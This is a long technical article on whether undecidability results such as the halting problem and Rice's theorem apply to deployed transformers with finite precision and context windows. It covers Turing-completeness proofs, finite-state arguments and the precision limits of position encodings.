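# When Undecidability Results Apply to Finite, Deployed Neural Networks

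## Undecidability, Rice's theorem and machines with finite memory

Computability theory studies which questions an algorithm can answer when there is no limit on its time or memory. Its best-known results show that for some families of yes-or-no questions about computer programs, such as whether a program will ever stop running, no single algorithm gives the right answer every time. Computer scientists call such a family undecidable.

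The classic undecidability results date from the 1930s to the 1950s and concern idealised computers whose memory never runs out. They now feature in debates about artificial intelligence because of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A neural network is a long arithmetic calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Several papers prove that transformers, under suitable idealisations, can compute whatever an idealised computer can. Some writers on AI safety conclude from these two findings that nobody can verify that an AI system will behave safely. But a model running in a data centre stores each value in a fixed number of bits and can process only a limited amount of text at once. Whether the theorems apply to such a model depends on their exact assumptions.

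### The Turing machine and the halting problem

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modeled a person calculating with pencil and paper. The paper becomes a tape divided into squares, each holding at most one symbol, and the person's states of mind become a finite number of internal states. At each step the machine reads one square. The symbol there and the current state determine what the machine does next. It may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end.

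Turing argued that the number of states should be finite because, with infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person computing would confuse them. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of rules but an unlimited tape, which is the only part that nobody can build.

Turing also showed how to write any machine's rules as a string of symbols, and constructed a universal machine that reads such a string from its tape and simulates the machine it describes. One program can therefore serve as the input to another, and the proof below relies on this.

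The halting problem is to decide, given any program p and any input x, whether p eventually stops when run on x. No algorithm does this correctly in every case. *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual argument in four steps.

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always stops, and correctly reports whether p halts on x.
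2. Write a program q that takes a program p as its input and runs H on the pair (p, p). In other words, q uses H to find out whether p halts on its own text.
3. If H reports that p halts, q goes into an endless loop. If H reports that p does not halt, q stops at once.
4. Now run q on its own text. It halts exactly when H reports that it does not. H is wrong about this case whatever it reports, which contradicts step 1.

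Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper, which proves that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, say 0. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper never uses the word "halt" and that its machines are meant to run forever, but they show that the printing and halting problems translate easily into each other. The short proof for halting appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey was still unaware of any printed proof when he wrote *An impossible program* (1965), where he called the result folklore among programmers and recalled hearing a proof from Turing in a railway carriage in 1953. The printing problem is arguably more relevant to AI, since people mostly want to know whether a system will ever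 produce a particular output.

If a program halts, running it long enough will show that. An observer can also recognise a repeating loop, because the whole machine, tape included, returns to an earlier configuration. The difficult cases, as Hamkins and Nenu note, are computations that neither halt nor repeat. For example, a program might search through larger and larger numbers for something that does not exist. Such a computation never returns to an earlier configuration, so it must keep using more memory.

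### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that, besides halting, almost every other question about a program's results is undecidable. In modern terms, the theorem is about computable functions, which may have no value on some inputs because the program never halts on them. If at least one computable function has a property S and at least one lacks it, then no algorithm can take an arbitrary program, always halt, and correctly report whether the function that the program computes has S. Rice stated an equivalent result for sets of numbers that a program can list.

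The textbook proof turns any decider for S into a decider for halting. Suppose that the function that is undefined on every input lacks S. (If it has S, the same argument works for "not S".) Let g be a program whose function has S. For any program p and input x, we can write a program r that, on every input y, runs p on x, discards the result, and then runs g on y. If p halts on x, then r computes the same function as g and has S. If p runs forever on x, then r never runs g, so its function is undefined on every input and lacks S. A decider for S could therefore determine whether p halts on x, which no algorithm can do for every p and x.

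Three conditions are built into the theorem. It has nothing to offer once any of them fails.

The program has to be arbitrary, because the proof needs a decider that can handle r, a program contrived solely to encode the halting problem. The same question may be decidable for a narrower class of programs, but not every restriction helps. Rice showed that restricting the class to programs that halt on every input makes no difference. Restricting it to the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those computed by programs whose loops each have an iteration limit fixed before the loop starts, does not help either. A guarantee that every run will end does not remove undecidability, because a question about the program's overall behaviour still covers infinitely many inputs.

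Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties, which depend on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. An example is returning 0 on every input. Having more than 500 lines is not a semantic property, and it can be decided by counting the lines. Stopping within 1,000 steps on input x is not semantic either, since two programs can compute the same function at different speeds, and it can be decided by running the program for 1,000 steps. Some non-semantic properties are still undecidable. Whether a program ever reaches line 40 of its code is a question about the code, and it is exactly as undecidable as halting.

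Finally, the theorem applies only to a tool that must eventually give a correct verdict on every program. A tool that sometimes answers "don't know" does not conflict with it. Termination provers, which look for proofs that a program will stop, are tools of this kind. For example, the T2 Temporal Prover could prove automatically that certain Windows device-driver routines always return.

### Classes and instances

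After explaining the theorem in plain language, Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The remark reflects the fact that undecidability applies only to a class of questions, such as "does program p halt?" for every p, and never to an instance, which is a single question in the class.

For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" is correct. An algorithm that answers the question therefore exists, even if nobody knows which of the two it is. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that searches for ever larger pairs of twin primes (primes two apart, like 11 and 13) and prints another digit for each pair it finds. Whether it prints infinitely many digits is a deep question in number theory, but it is decidable in the technical sense, by a program one line long. The same reasoning applies to any finite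 list of questions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a program that prints the right set exists.

This is no practical help to someone who has to find a correct program and show that it is correct, because "decidable" means only that such a program exists. But the same point also limits what undecidability can prove about a particular program. Because halting is undecidable, any given sound system of axioms must leave some facts about halting unproved, but the program someone cares about need not be one of the unprovable cases.

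However, one program can correspond to infinitely many instances of a problem, one for each input. Davis introduced the term "halting problem" for the problem of deciding whether one particular machine Z halts from any given starting situation. If Z is universal, this problem is undecidable, because Z's input can contain any program. Questions about a single AI model with fixed weights could likewise form an undecidable class if its inputs could be arbitrarily long and it had unlimited working memory.

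### What changes when memory is finite

A machine with b bits of memory instead of a tape has at most 2^b states, where b counts everything that can change while the machine runs, including its current place in the program. We assume that the machine is deterministic and receives no input after it starts.

A machine whose entire state is stored in b bits has at most 2^b possible states. If it has not halted after 2^b steps, it has passed through 2^b + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so some state has occurred twice. Since the next state depends only on the present one, the machine will repeat the same loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable for these machines by running them for 2^b steps and checking whether they have halted.

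One can check this by hand with b = 3. The eight states, 000 to 111, are the numbers 0 to 7 in binary. Suppose the machine halts when it reaches 111, and each step adds 2, dropping any carry beyond the third bit.

| Step | Starting from 001 | Starting from 000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 001 | 000 |
| 1 | 011 | 010 |
| 2 | 101 | 100 |
| 3 | 111, halts | 110 |
| 4 | | 000, a repeat |

The machine halts after three steps if it starts from 001. If it starts from 000, it returns to 000 after four steps, so it never halts. For any rule and starting state, eight steps are enough to determine whether the machine halts. The longest halting run visits every state once and takes seven steps, as happens when the machine starts from 000 and adds 1 at each step.

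The contradiction proof does not rule out a checker for b-bit machines. The program q in that proof contains the checker as a subroutine, and a checker that stores a copy of a b-bit machine's state and also counts up to 2^b needs more than b bits. So q is not a b-bit machine, and the checker's guarantee does not cover it.

If a machine takes in inputs or random bits as it runs, each state can have several possible successors, and the question becomes whether some sequence of inputs leads to a halting or forbidden state. An algorithm can answer this by listing the states reachable within one step of the start, then within two, and so on until the list stops growing, which happens within 2^b rounds.

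Marvin Minsky discussed machines with finite memory in his 1967 textbook, *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*. Shores (2009), summarizing the book's opening chapters in *The Abstract Machines of Computation Theory*, notes that such machines can be described completely, without approximation, because they are finite. Minsky observed that a machine of this kind, if left to itself, will fall into a repeating pattern no longer than its number of states. He also cautioned against relying much on finiteness alone. A machine with a million two-state parts has 2^1,000,000 states, a number about 300,000 digits long, and could take far longer than the lifetime of a galaxy to complete such a cycle. Running a machine until it repeats can be impractical even for much smaller machines. At a billion steps per second, a machine with 64 bits of memory could take about 585 years to go through its 2^64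 states.

### Measuring the cost

Finite memory thus makes the problem solvable by an algorithm, though the algorithm may need a lot of time or memory. Complexity theory studies how the time or memory that an algorithm needs grows with the length n of its input. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^3, and exponential if it is more like 2^n. The terms below recur throughout the literature on verifying neural networks.

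| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Finite automaton | A machine with a fixed, finite set of states that reads its input once, symbol by symbol, and accepts or rejects according to the state it ends in |
| Regular language | A set of strings whose members, and no others, some finite automaton accepts |
| P | Questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time |
| NP | Questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time |
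| co-NP | Questions for which every "no" has such a certificate |
| PSPACE | Questions that an algorithm can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes |
| NEXPTIME | The counterpart of NP in which the certificate, and the time to check it, may be exponential |
| EXPSPACE | Questions that an algorithm can answer with exponential memory |

Suppose that a network takes inputs of n bits. Deciding whether any input makes it produce a forbidden output is in NP, because a bad input is a certificate that can be checked by running the network on it. Deciding whether the network is safe on all n-bit inputs is the complementary problem, so it is in co-NP. Halting for a b-bit machine is in PSPACE, provided that each step is easy to compute, because the method above may need 2^b steps but only about 2b bits of memory, half for a copy of the machine's state and half for the counter.

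P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, PSPACE in NEXPTIME, and NEXPTIME in EXPSPACE. Some of these containments are not known to be strict. For example, NP is only conjectured to be strictly larger than P, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes this conjecture as often regarded as the most fundamental in the field. But NEXPTIME has been proved to be strictly larger than P. A problem is hard for a complexity class if every problem in the class translates efficiently into it, so a problem that is hard for NEXPTIME has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP.

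Hardness results, like undecidability results, apply to an infinite family of questions and do not establish how difficult any single one is. They describe how the required computation grows as the questions get larger, so a particular network may be easy to check even though the general problem is hard.

### Sound and complete verifiers

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes formal verification as modelling both the system and the requirement mathematically, then using an algorithm to determine whether they are compatible. Modelling the requirement can already be a problem. For a network that labels photographs of animals, nobody can express "calls a dog a dog" mathematically, because that would require defining which pictures show dogs. One can, however, express the requirement that a small change to the picture does not change the label.

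A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property in question, and complete if it certifies every system that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Rice's theorem implies that no verifier that always stops can be both sound and complete for a non-trivial semantic property of arbitrary programs.

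A verifier can be sound and complete for halting if it doesn't have to always stop. It can run p on x and issue a certificate if p halts. But if p runs forever, so does the verifier, and its user never learns whether to keep waiting. For machines with b bits of memory, running the machine for 2^b steps is a sound and complete method that always stops, but it can take a long time. Verifiers for real software are commonly sound but incomplete, so they fail to certify some correct systems.

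### A deployed transformer as a computing device

A language model in use is a finite machine with some software around it. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. Its weights no longer change, and both the weights and the intermediate results are in a fixed number format, often with 16 bits or fewer per number. This number of bits is the model's precision.

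One pass through the network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) treats the network as a function T from a window of N tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. A decoding rule D then selects one token, such as the most probable, and the software adds it to the text and runs the network again. Some of the tokens may be chain of thought, intermediate text that the model writes and reads back before it answers. The loop ends when the model produces a special end token or the output reaches a limit set by the operator.

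When the text no longer fits in the window, a third component, the context manager C, decides which tokens go in. It may summarize the earlier text, slide the window along, or fetch passages from outside storage. Cui and colleagues, who named this component, call T, D and C together a fixed Transformer system. Such a fixed system is one model with fixed weights, number format and context window, plus the software that runs it.

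Between passes, the network retains nothing that it could not recompute from the tokens. Real systems store intermediate results only to save time. If the software keeps no more text than fits in the window, the tokens in the window are the machine's whole memory. A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a window of three, whose software keeps only the latest three tokens, has 4^3 = 64 possible full windows. With a deterministic decoding rule, the model amounts to a table of 64 rows, one for each window. Once its window is full, it will either stop or return to an earlier window within 64 steps, and if it returns, it will repeat the same cycle from then on. A real model has vastly more possible windows, but still a finite number.

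Networks with finite memory can still behave in extremely complex ways. Minsky proved that for any finite-state machine, there is a neural network that can simulate it. *Minsky's neural automata* restates this theorem.

An output limit settles the halting question, because a system that may write at most 4,000 tokens per reply will stop. People still want to know which tokens it will write before it stops. If the surrounding software also has a fixed amount of memory, that is a question about a finite machine. Cui and colleagues point out that the definition of a context manager is broad enough to include one that executes arbitrary programs. If those programs have unlimited storage, the whole system is as powerful as a Turing machine, even if the network contributes nothing.

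## What it means to call a transformer Turing-complete

People who call transformers Turing-complete usually mean that the network itself can carry out any computation using only the tokens it has written as memory, without surrounding software that provides unlimited storage. The idea has spread well beyond theory. In *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, Poggio and Buchet (2026) answer the criticism that language models only stitch together likely patterns by calling the transformer "a fully capable, programmable computer".

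### The definition

Turing-completeness is a property of a class of systems. A class is Turing-complete if, for every function that some Turing machine can compute, it contains one system that computes that function on inputs of any length. Different functions may need different systems, but a single system has to handle every input to its function. A program for column addition computes addition in this sense because it works on numbers of any length. An eight-digit pocket calculator does not, and neither does any member of a series of calculators with eight, nine, ten and more digits, since each of them fails on longer numbers.

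Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic gave the best-known proof that transformers are Turing-complete in *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021), having first announced it in 2019. They work with yes-or-no questions and call a class of networks Turing-complete if, for every decidable set of strings, some network in the class accepts exactly the strings in that set. They also require that the step that turns symbols into numbers and the test for acceptance both be easy to compute, so that neither can do the hard part of the computation.

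Their proof goes beyond this definition by also covering sets whose members a program can recognise even though it runs forever on everything else. For example, one of their networks accepts a program and an input exactly when the program halts on that input, and otherwise writes tokens forever.

### A network without a tape

A Turing machine can overwrite its tape, but a transformer can only add tokens and look back at earlier ones. It also applies a fixed number of layers per token, while a Turing machine may need any number of steps. *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024), a set of lecture slides, explains how the proofs get around both problems. The network writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the state it enters, the symbol it writes and the direction in which it moves. Adding up the recorded moves gives the machine's position on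 the tape. The symbol in a cell is whatever the machine wrote there on its most recent visit, or the original input symbol if it has never been there.

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each position in the text use information from earlier positions. For each position, the attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores each available position by comparing that position's key with the current position's query, then outputs an average of the values, weighted according to the scores. Models in practical use have softmax attention, which gives every available position some positive weight. The proofs use average hard attention, which divides all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. In an example from Chiang and colleagues, scores of 0, 1 and 1 produce softmax weights of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, and hard-attention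 weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately.

Pérez and colleagues follow the original transformer design, in which an encoder reads the input and a separate decoder writes the output. They need one encoder layer and three decoder layers, and each decoder layer performs a different task.

1. **Apply the machine's rules.** The latest token contains the machine's current state and the symbol it is reading. A feed-forward network looks up this pair in the machine's table of rules and finds the next state, the symbol to write and the move. The table is finite, so it fits into the weights.
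2. **Find the position.** Every score in this layer is the same, so attention takes a plain average of all moves so far, counting a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1. The average equals the number of the machine's new cell divided by the number of steps.
3. **Read the cell.** Attention finds the most recent step at which the machine was on this cell and copies the symbol it wrote there.

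A final function combines the new state and the new symbol into the next token, and the cycle repeats. While the machine is still reading its input, the network copies the symbols from the encoder instead.

Reading the cell is the hardest part, because one score has to pick out the right cell and also the latest visit to it. Let c be the cell that the machine is about to read, and c_j the cell it was on at an earlier step j. The latest step is i, and ε_k stands for 1/(k + 1). Pérez and colleagues choose queries and keys whose product is

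ε_i ε_j (c − c_j + ε_i ε_j / 3),

and attention goes to the step for which this product is closest to zero. If c_j is a different cell, the product is at least (2/3)ε_i² away from zero. If it is the same cell, the product is at most (1/3)ε_i² away. Any visit to the right cell therefore beats any visit to a wrong one. Among visits to the right cell, the product is smallest for the largest j, which is the most recent visit.

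If the machine has never visited the cell, the product is closest to zero for the latest step, i. The machine moves at every step, so it cannot have been on this cell at step i. The network can therefore treat a result of i as meaning the cell is new, and it supplies a blank.

Today's language models have only a decoder, which reads the prompt and its own output as one sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) proves Turing-completeness for this design. The proof also covers Turing machines with several tapes, using a number of tokens proportional to the number of steps the machine takes. This saves tokens because converting such a machine to a single tape can square the number of steps.

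*Transformers with intermediate steps*, a chapter of 2024 course notes from the University of Notre Dame, combines their proof with the one by Pérez and colleagues. Suppose the machine is now on cell h and was on cell v at an earlier step. The score for that earlier step is v(2h − v), plus a small bonus for being recent. The first term is h² when v equals h, and at least 1 lower for any other cell because cells are numbered with whole numbers. The bonus never exceeds 1/2, so it can favor the later of two visits to cell h but cannot raise another cell's score above cell h's.

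### A worked example

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) illustrates its construction with a machine that replaces ab with cb, run on the input aab. The following rules define such a machine, which starts in the state "seek" on cell 0. In the state "seen", it has just passed an a, and in "fix", it has gone back to replace one.

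| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | a | a | +1 | seen |
| seek | b | b | +1 | seek |
| seen | a | a | +1 | seen |
| seen | b | b | −1 | fix |
| fix | a | c | +1 | seek |
| seek or seen | blank | | | halt |

The transformer receives aab as its prompt and writes one token per step. Each token lists the next state, the symbol written and the move.

| Step | Cell (sum of moves so far) | Latest earlier visit | Symbol read | Token written |
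|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | a, from the prompt | (seen, a, +1) |
| 2 | 1 | none | a, from the prompt | (seen, a, +1) |
| 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | none | b, from the prompt | (fix, b, −1) |
| 4 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | step 2 | a | (seek, c, +1) |
| 5 | 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 | step 3 | b | (seek, b, +1) |
| 6 | 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | none | blank | halt |

The tape is spread across several tokens, and the latest symbol written to each cell gives its current contents. Here those symbols are a from step 1, c from step 4 and b from step 5, so the tape is acb.

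The scores from the course notes can be checked by hand. At step 5 the machine is on cell 2, and in the four earlier steps it was on cells 0, 1, 2 and 1. The formula v(4 − v) gives those steps scores of 0, 3, 4 and 3, so attention selects step 3 and the network reads b. If the machine later returned to cell 1, steps 2 and 4 would tie on this term, and the bonus for being recent would select step 4. Without that bonus, hard attention would blend the old a with the new c.

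Brösamle and Eckstein's tokens also record the new state, the symbol written and the move. But every few steps (two in their example), their transformer writes out the machine's position in binary, starting with the lowest digit. With the rules above, the machine is on cell 2, or 10 in binary, after two steps, so the transformer would write 0 and then 1. They have also written software that compiles Turing machines into working transformers, and they tested it on random machines. A programmer can therefore produce and run weights that simulate a Turing machine, within the length limits the transformer was built for.

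### Where the idealisations enter

The network receives the machine's position as an average of its moves. In the course notes' version, the average at step 4 covers eight tokens: the three prompt tokens, a start marker, an opening token for the initial state, and the three recorded steps. The first five count as moves of zero, so the network gets 1/8 and must convert it to cell 1. After a million tokens, the averages for neighbouring cells differ by only one millionth. The numbers that mark each token's place in the text also grow without limit. Pérez and colleagues assume exact arithmetic with fractions of any length, and prove that their transformers are not Turing-complete at fixed precision.

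The simulation also needs a growing window, because the position depends on every move since the start and the latest visit to a cell can be arbitrarily far back. If the token for step 2 had dropped out of the window, the network could not have determined at step 4 what was in cell 1.

Hard attention lets the network copy one symbol exactly, whereas softmax would mix in a little of every other symbol. Pérez and colleagues describe hard attention as fundamental to their proof and leave the softmax case open.

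### Fixed systems and scaling families

Cui and colleagues argue that, under these assumptions, the theorems apply to a scaling family rather than a fixed system. A scaling family is a series of models whose window, precision or size grows with the input. They surveyed fourteen papers that claim Turing-completeness for transformers, or that readers often take to do so, and classified all of them as results about scaling families. All fourteen let the window grow, and only two keep the precision constant. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, hold the number of bits constant, but their window grows in proportion to the tape the machine uses. Brösamle and Eckstein keep the precision low by letting the network become deeper and wider as the permitted running time increases.

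Cui and colleagues compare such families to Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so one built for eight bits cannot accept a ninth. John Savage showed in 1972 that if a Turing machine answers a question in T(n) steps on inputs of length n, then for each n some circuit answers it for inputs of that length, using a number of gates at most proportional to T(n)². This result does not make any single circuit Turing-complete.

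Families can be too powerful to be a good model of computation. For each number n, either a circuit that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" correctly reports whether the nth program halts. A family of circuits that solves the halting problem therefore exists, but no algorithm can work out which circuits belong to it. The transformer constructions avoid this problem because they give an explicit recipe for the weights for each Turing machine.

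In the proof by Pérez and colleagues, the weights do not depend on the length of the input. The network's internal vectors have 2Q + 4S + 11 entries, where Q is the number of the machine's states and S the number of its symbols. A machine with four states and four symbols needs 35 entries, whether it runs for ten steps or ten billion. Only the precision of the arithmetic and the length of the context window grow. It therefore seems odd to call this a family of different models in the same sense as a family of circuits, where the circuit for nine-bit inputs may have nothing in common with the one for eight-bit inputs.

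Cui and colleagues concede part of this point in a footnote on their conference poster. They write that a longer window usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, but that the same parameters are not guaranteed to work reliably over the longer text. They therefore treat the window's length as a property of the model. This is a good reason for trained models, but a weaker one for a network built by hand that is provably correct at every length as long as the arithmetic is exact.

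Their paper grew out of a blog post that takes the opposite view on this issue, Akhlaghpour's *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023). The version revised in 2024 covers sixteen papers. By Akhlaghpour's count, five wrongly claim that their model is Turing-complete, and eight present models that are Turing-complete but differ from real transformers in critical ways. Most of the remaining papers make no such claim but are easy to misread.

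Akhlaghpour also argued in the original post that transformers could not be Turing-complete because a finite-state machine can simulate any of them. Akhlaghpour later withdrew this argument after learning that the design sets no maximum length for the text. In the revised post, limited precision is a matter of implementation too, because someone who needs more digits can switch to a longer number format, just as they can switch to a computer with more memory. Akhlaghpour does, however, reject proofs that need infinite precision or that change the essential workings of a transformer.

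The best argument for calling transformers Turing-complete is the comparison with computer memory. Every physical computer is finite, but programmers still call their languages Turing-complete because a language's definition sets no limit on memory, so a program that runs out of space on one computer can run unchanged on a larger one. "Transformer" can likewise refer to an abstract design, and the theorems show that this design, with exact arithmetic and hard attention, can express every algorithm.

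But the same comparison shows why the theorems do not settle questions about a deployed model. Python is Turing-complete, yet whether a given Python program will halt on a given laptop with no outside input or storage is decidable, as it is for any finite machine. A company that runs a model has chosen a number format and a context window, and any guarantee about the model's behaviour has to apply to the model with those choices made, whether or not the Pérez network counts as a single transformer.

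### One model, programmed by its prompt

In the constructions so far, each Turing machine gets its own transformer, with the machine's rules built into the weights. In practice, however, one language model performs many tasks, and the prompt determines which. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that there is a single transformer of finite size such that, for every computable function, some finite prompt makes the transformer compute that function on any input that follows. This transformer is the counterpart of Turing's universal machine, which reads another machine's rules from its tape.

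A prompt has to describe the function in a fixed vocabulary, but Turing machines can have any number of states. Qiu and colleagues therefore designed a simple programming language for a machine with two tapes, A and B, whose cells contain 0 or 1. An instruction can move left or right on one of the tapes, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell contains a 0 (or a 1), or halt. They encode the input bit 0 as 10 and 1 as 11, so that 00 can stand for a blank.

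A program that flips a single bit needs six instructions in this language:

1. Move right on tape A.
2. If the cell contains a 1, jump to instruction 5.
3. Write a 1.
4. Halt.
5. Write a 0.
6. Halt.

Given the bit 0, written as 10, the program moves to the second cell, finds a 0 and replaces it with a 1. The tape now contains 11, which stands for the bit 1.

The prompt contains the program, and the transformer executes it by recording the steps in its chain of thought, much as in the earlier constructions. It starts by simulating the steps that write the input onto tape A. A computation that takes a Turing machine t steps needs at most on the order of t log t tokens, so using one transformer for all programs adds little overhead.

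Qiu and colleagues also rule out some trivial explanations. The transformer cannot have memorised every computable function, because there are infinitely many and its size is finite. The prompt cannot list every answer, because a function can have infinitely many inputs. The software that encodes the input and extracts the answer cannot be computing the functions itself, because it runs in time proportional to the length of the text it handles, which is too little for many functions.

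This result most resembles a deployed language model because the weights are fixed. It also bears on undecidability, because this transformer is universal, and questions about a single universal program can form an undecidable class. However, the proof assumes exact arithmetic and hard attention, and the window has to hold the program, the input and the whole record of the computation. Only finitely many prompts fit in a window of N tokens, so most programs cannot even be entered. Cui and colleagues therefore class this result, too, as a scaling family.

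### What weights can express and what training finds

All of these theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but they do not imply that training will find the weights used in the proofs. Training adjusts a language model's weights step by step to improve its output, not to simulate a Turing machine. Pérez and colleagues note that Turing-completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice.

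Brösamle and Eckstein investigated this gap by training small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles. The models learned from written records of a standard search algorithm's steps to imitate the algorithm, which fills in cells and backtracks when it gets stuck. Six-layer models did badly on puzzles that required many more tokens than those in training. When the training puzzles required up to 16,384 tokens, the six-layer model did poorly even on puzzles well below that length. Adding two layers fixed this, while doubling the arithmetic precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. Better weights could presumably have improved the six-layer models, but training did not produce them.

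Other models in the experiment regularly wrote a summary of the search so far and continued from the summary alone. A twelve-layer model of this kind, trained only on puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96 percent of 10,000 randomly chosen test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which each required between one and nine million tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein attribute this to the search needing no more memory for a hard puzzle than for an easy one.

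The Sudoku results show that training can produce a model that follows an algorithm for millions of steps, but they cover only one algorithm, and the training data spelled out every step. Brösamle and Eckstein found that their own theorems, which call for a larger network rather than more precise arithmetic, matched these results better than earlier theorems that rely on high precision. They caution that a transformer cannot always learn what it can express. For example, transformers are hard to train on tasks that a finite automaton can do.

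The gap between constructed and trained transformers matters for verification because the proof of Rice's theorem relies on programs contrived to encode the halting problem. The completeness theorems show that, under their idealisations, such programs also exist among transformers. A developer could even build a Turing machine into the weights on purpose, as Brösamle and Eckstein's compiler does. Only studying a trained model can show whether its weights are anything like that.

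## Unbounded precision and hard attention

Two of the idealisations in the completeness proofs, unlimited precision and hard attention, concern the arithmetic inside the network. The result does not depend equally on both. Unlimited precision is older and goes back to proofs about recurrent networks, an earlier design that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a fixed number of values at each step.

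### A stack in one number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine. A recurrent network cannot access earlier tokens, so it has to store the whole tape in the current values of its units.

Siegelmann and Sontag split the tape at the machine's current cell and treat each half as a stack, a list that changes only at one end. When the machine moves, the network takes a symbol off one stack and puts one on the other. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) implements the construction and illustrates it with a check for balanced brackets, in which one stack holds the unread input and the other holds the unmatched opening brackets.

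Each stack is a single fraction in base 4. The digit 1 represents a stored 0, the digit 3 represents a stored 1, and the top symbol comes right after the point. An empty stack is 0. For example, a stack that reads 1, 0, 1, 1 from the top has the digits 3, 1, 3, 3, so its value is

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 + 3/256 = 223/256 ≈ 0.871.

The network can then work on the stack with simple arithmetic. Below, q is the stack's value, b is the symbol being added or removed, and σ replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

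| Operation | Formula | Result for q = 223/256 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | σ(4q − 2) | σ(1.48) = 1 |
| Check whether the stack is empty | σ(4q) | 1, so it is not empty |
| Remove the top symbol | 4q − 2b − 1 | 31/64, the stack 0, 1, 1 |
| Add a 0 | q/4 + b/2 + 1/4 | 479/1024, the stack 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 |

The unused digits 0 and 2 leave gaps between the possible values. A stack with 0 on top is always below 1/2 and a stack with 1 on top is always at least 3/4, so σ can distinguish them. In base 2, the stacks 0111…1 and 1000…0 would have almost the same value, and no formula this simple could separate them.

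Each base-4 digit takes up two binary digits, so every bit on the stack needs two bits of precision. In binary, 223/256 is 0.11011111. It has eight significant bits, the most that bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can hold. (The format uses the rest for the sign and the size of the number.) Adding a fifth symbol, 0, gives 479/1024, which needs nine bits, so bfloat16 rounds it to 480/1024. If the network then removes the symbols one by one, it still reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, but the remaining value is 1 instead of 0. Removing a 1 from a stack with the value 1 leaves 1 again, so the network will read 1s from the empty stack forever.

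The standard 32-bit format has 24 significant bits, enough for 12 symbols, and the 64-bit format holds 26. A tape with a million used cells needs about two million bits, divided between the two stacks.

Apart from precision, the construction needs few resources. About 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, and the network's running time is proportional to the machine's. *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) described an earlier version that stored the tape in unary, like tally marks, and was exponentially slower.

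The 1992 paper also shows that undecidability depends on unbounded precision. Whether a given unit in such a network ever takes the value 0 is undecidable, but the question becomes decidable if units can output only 0 or 1, because the network then has finitely many states. With arbitrary real weights, the networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can, which is why Siegelmann and Sontag allow only rational weights.

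A recurrent network that keeps D numbers at a fixed precision of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states, as *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes. It can therefore recognise only regular languages. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) adds that training is unlikely to find weights that exploit arbitrary precision, even though people can construct them by hand.

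### Telling positions apart

Transformers need far less precision because their tokens can store the tape, as in the proof by Pérez and colleagues. They need digits mainly to track positions. The 2024 survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, lists i, 1/i and 1/i² among the numbers that theoretical papers use to encode position i.

The code 1/i soon fails in bfloat16. Between 1/256 and 1/128, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/32,768 apart. The codes for positions i and i + 1 differ by 1/(i(i + 1)), which first drops below this spacing at i = 181, because 181 × 182 = 32,942. From then on, two codes can round to the same number, and the first pair to do so is 190 and 191:

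- 1/190 = 172.46/32,768, which rounds to 172/32,768
- 1/191 = 171.56/32,768, which also rounds to 172/32,768

Each additional bit of precision doubles the distance at which neighbouring positions first become indistinguishable. In the 32-bit format, this happens shortly after position 11.8 million. Keeping a million neighbouring positions distinct takes 21 significant bits.

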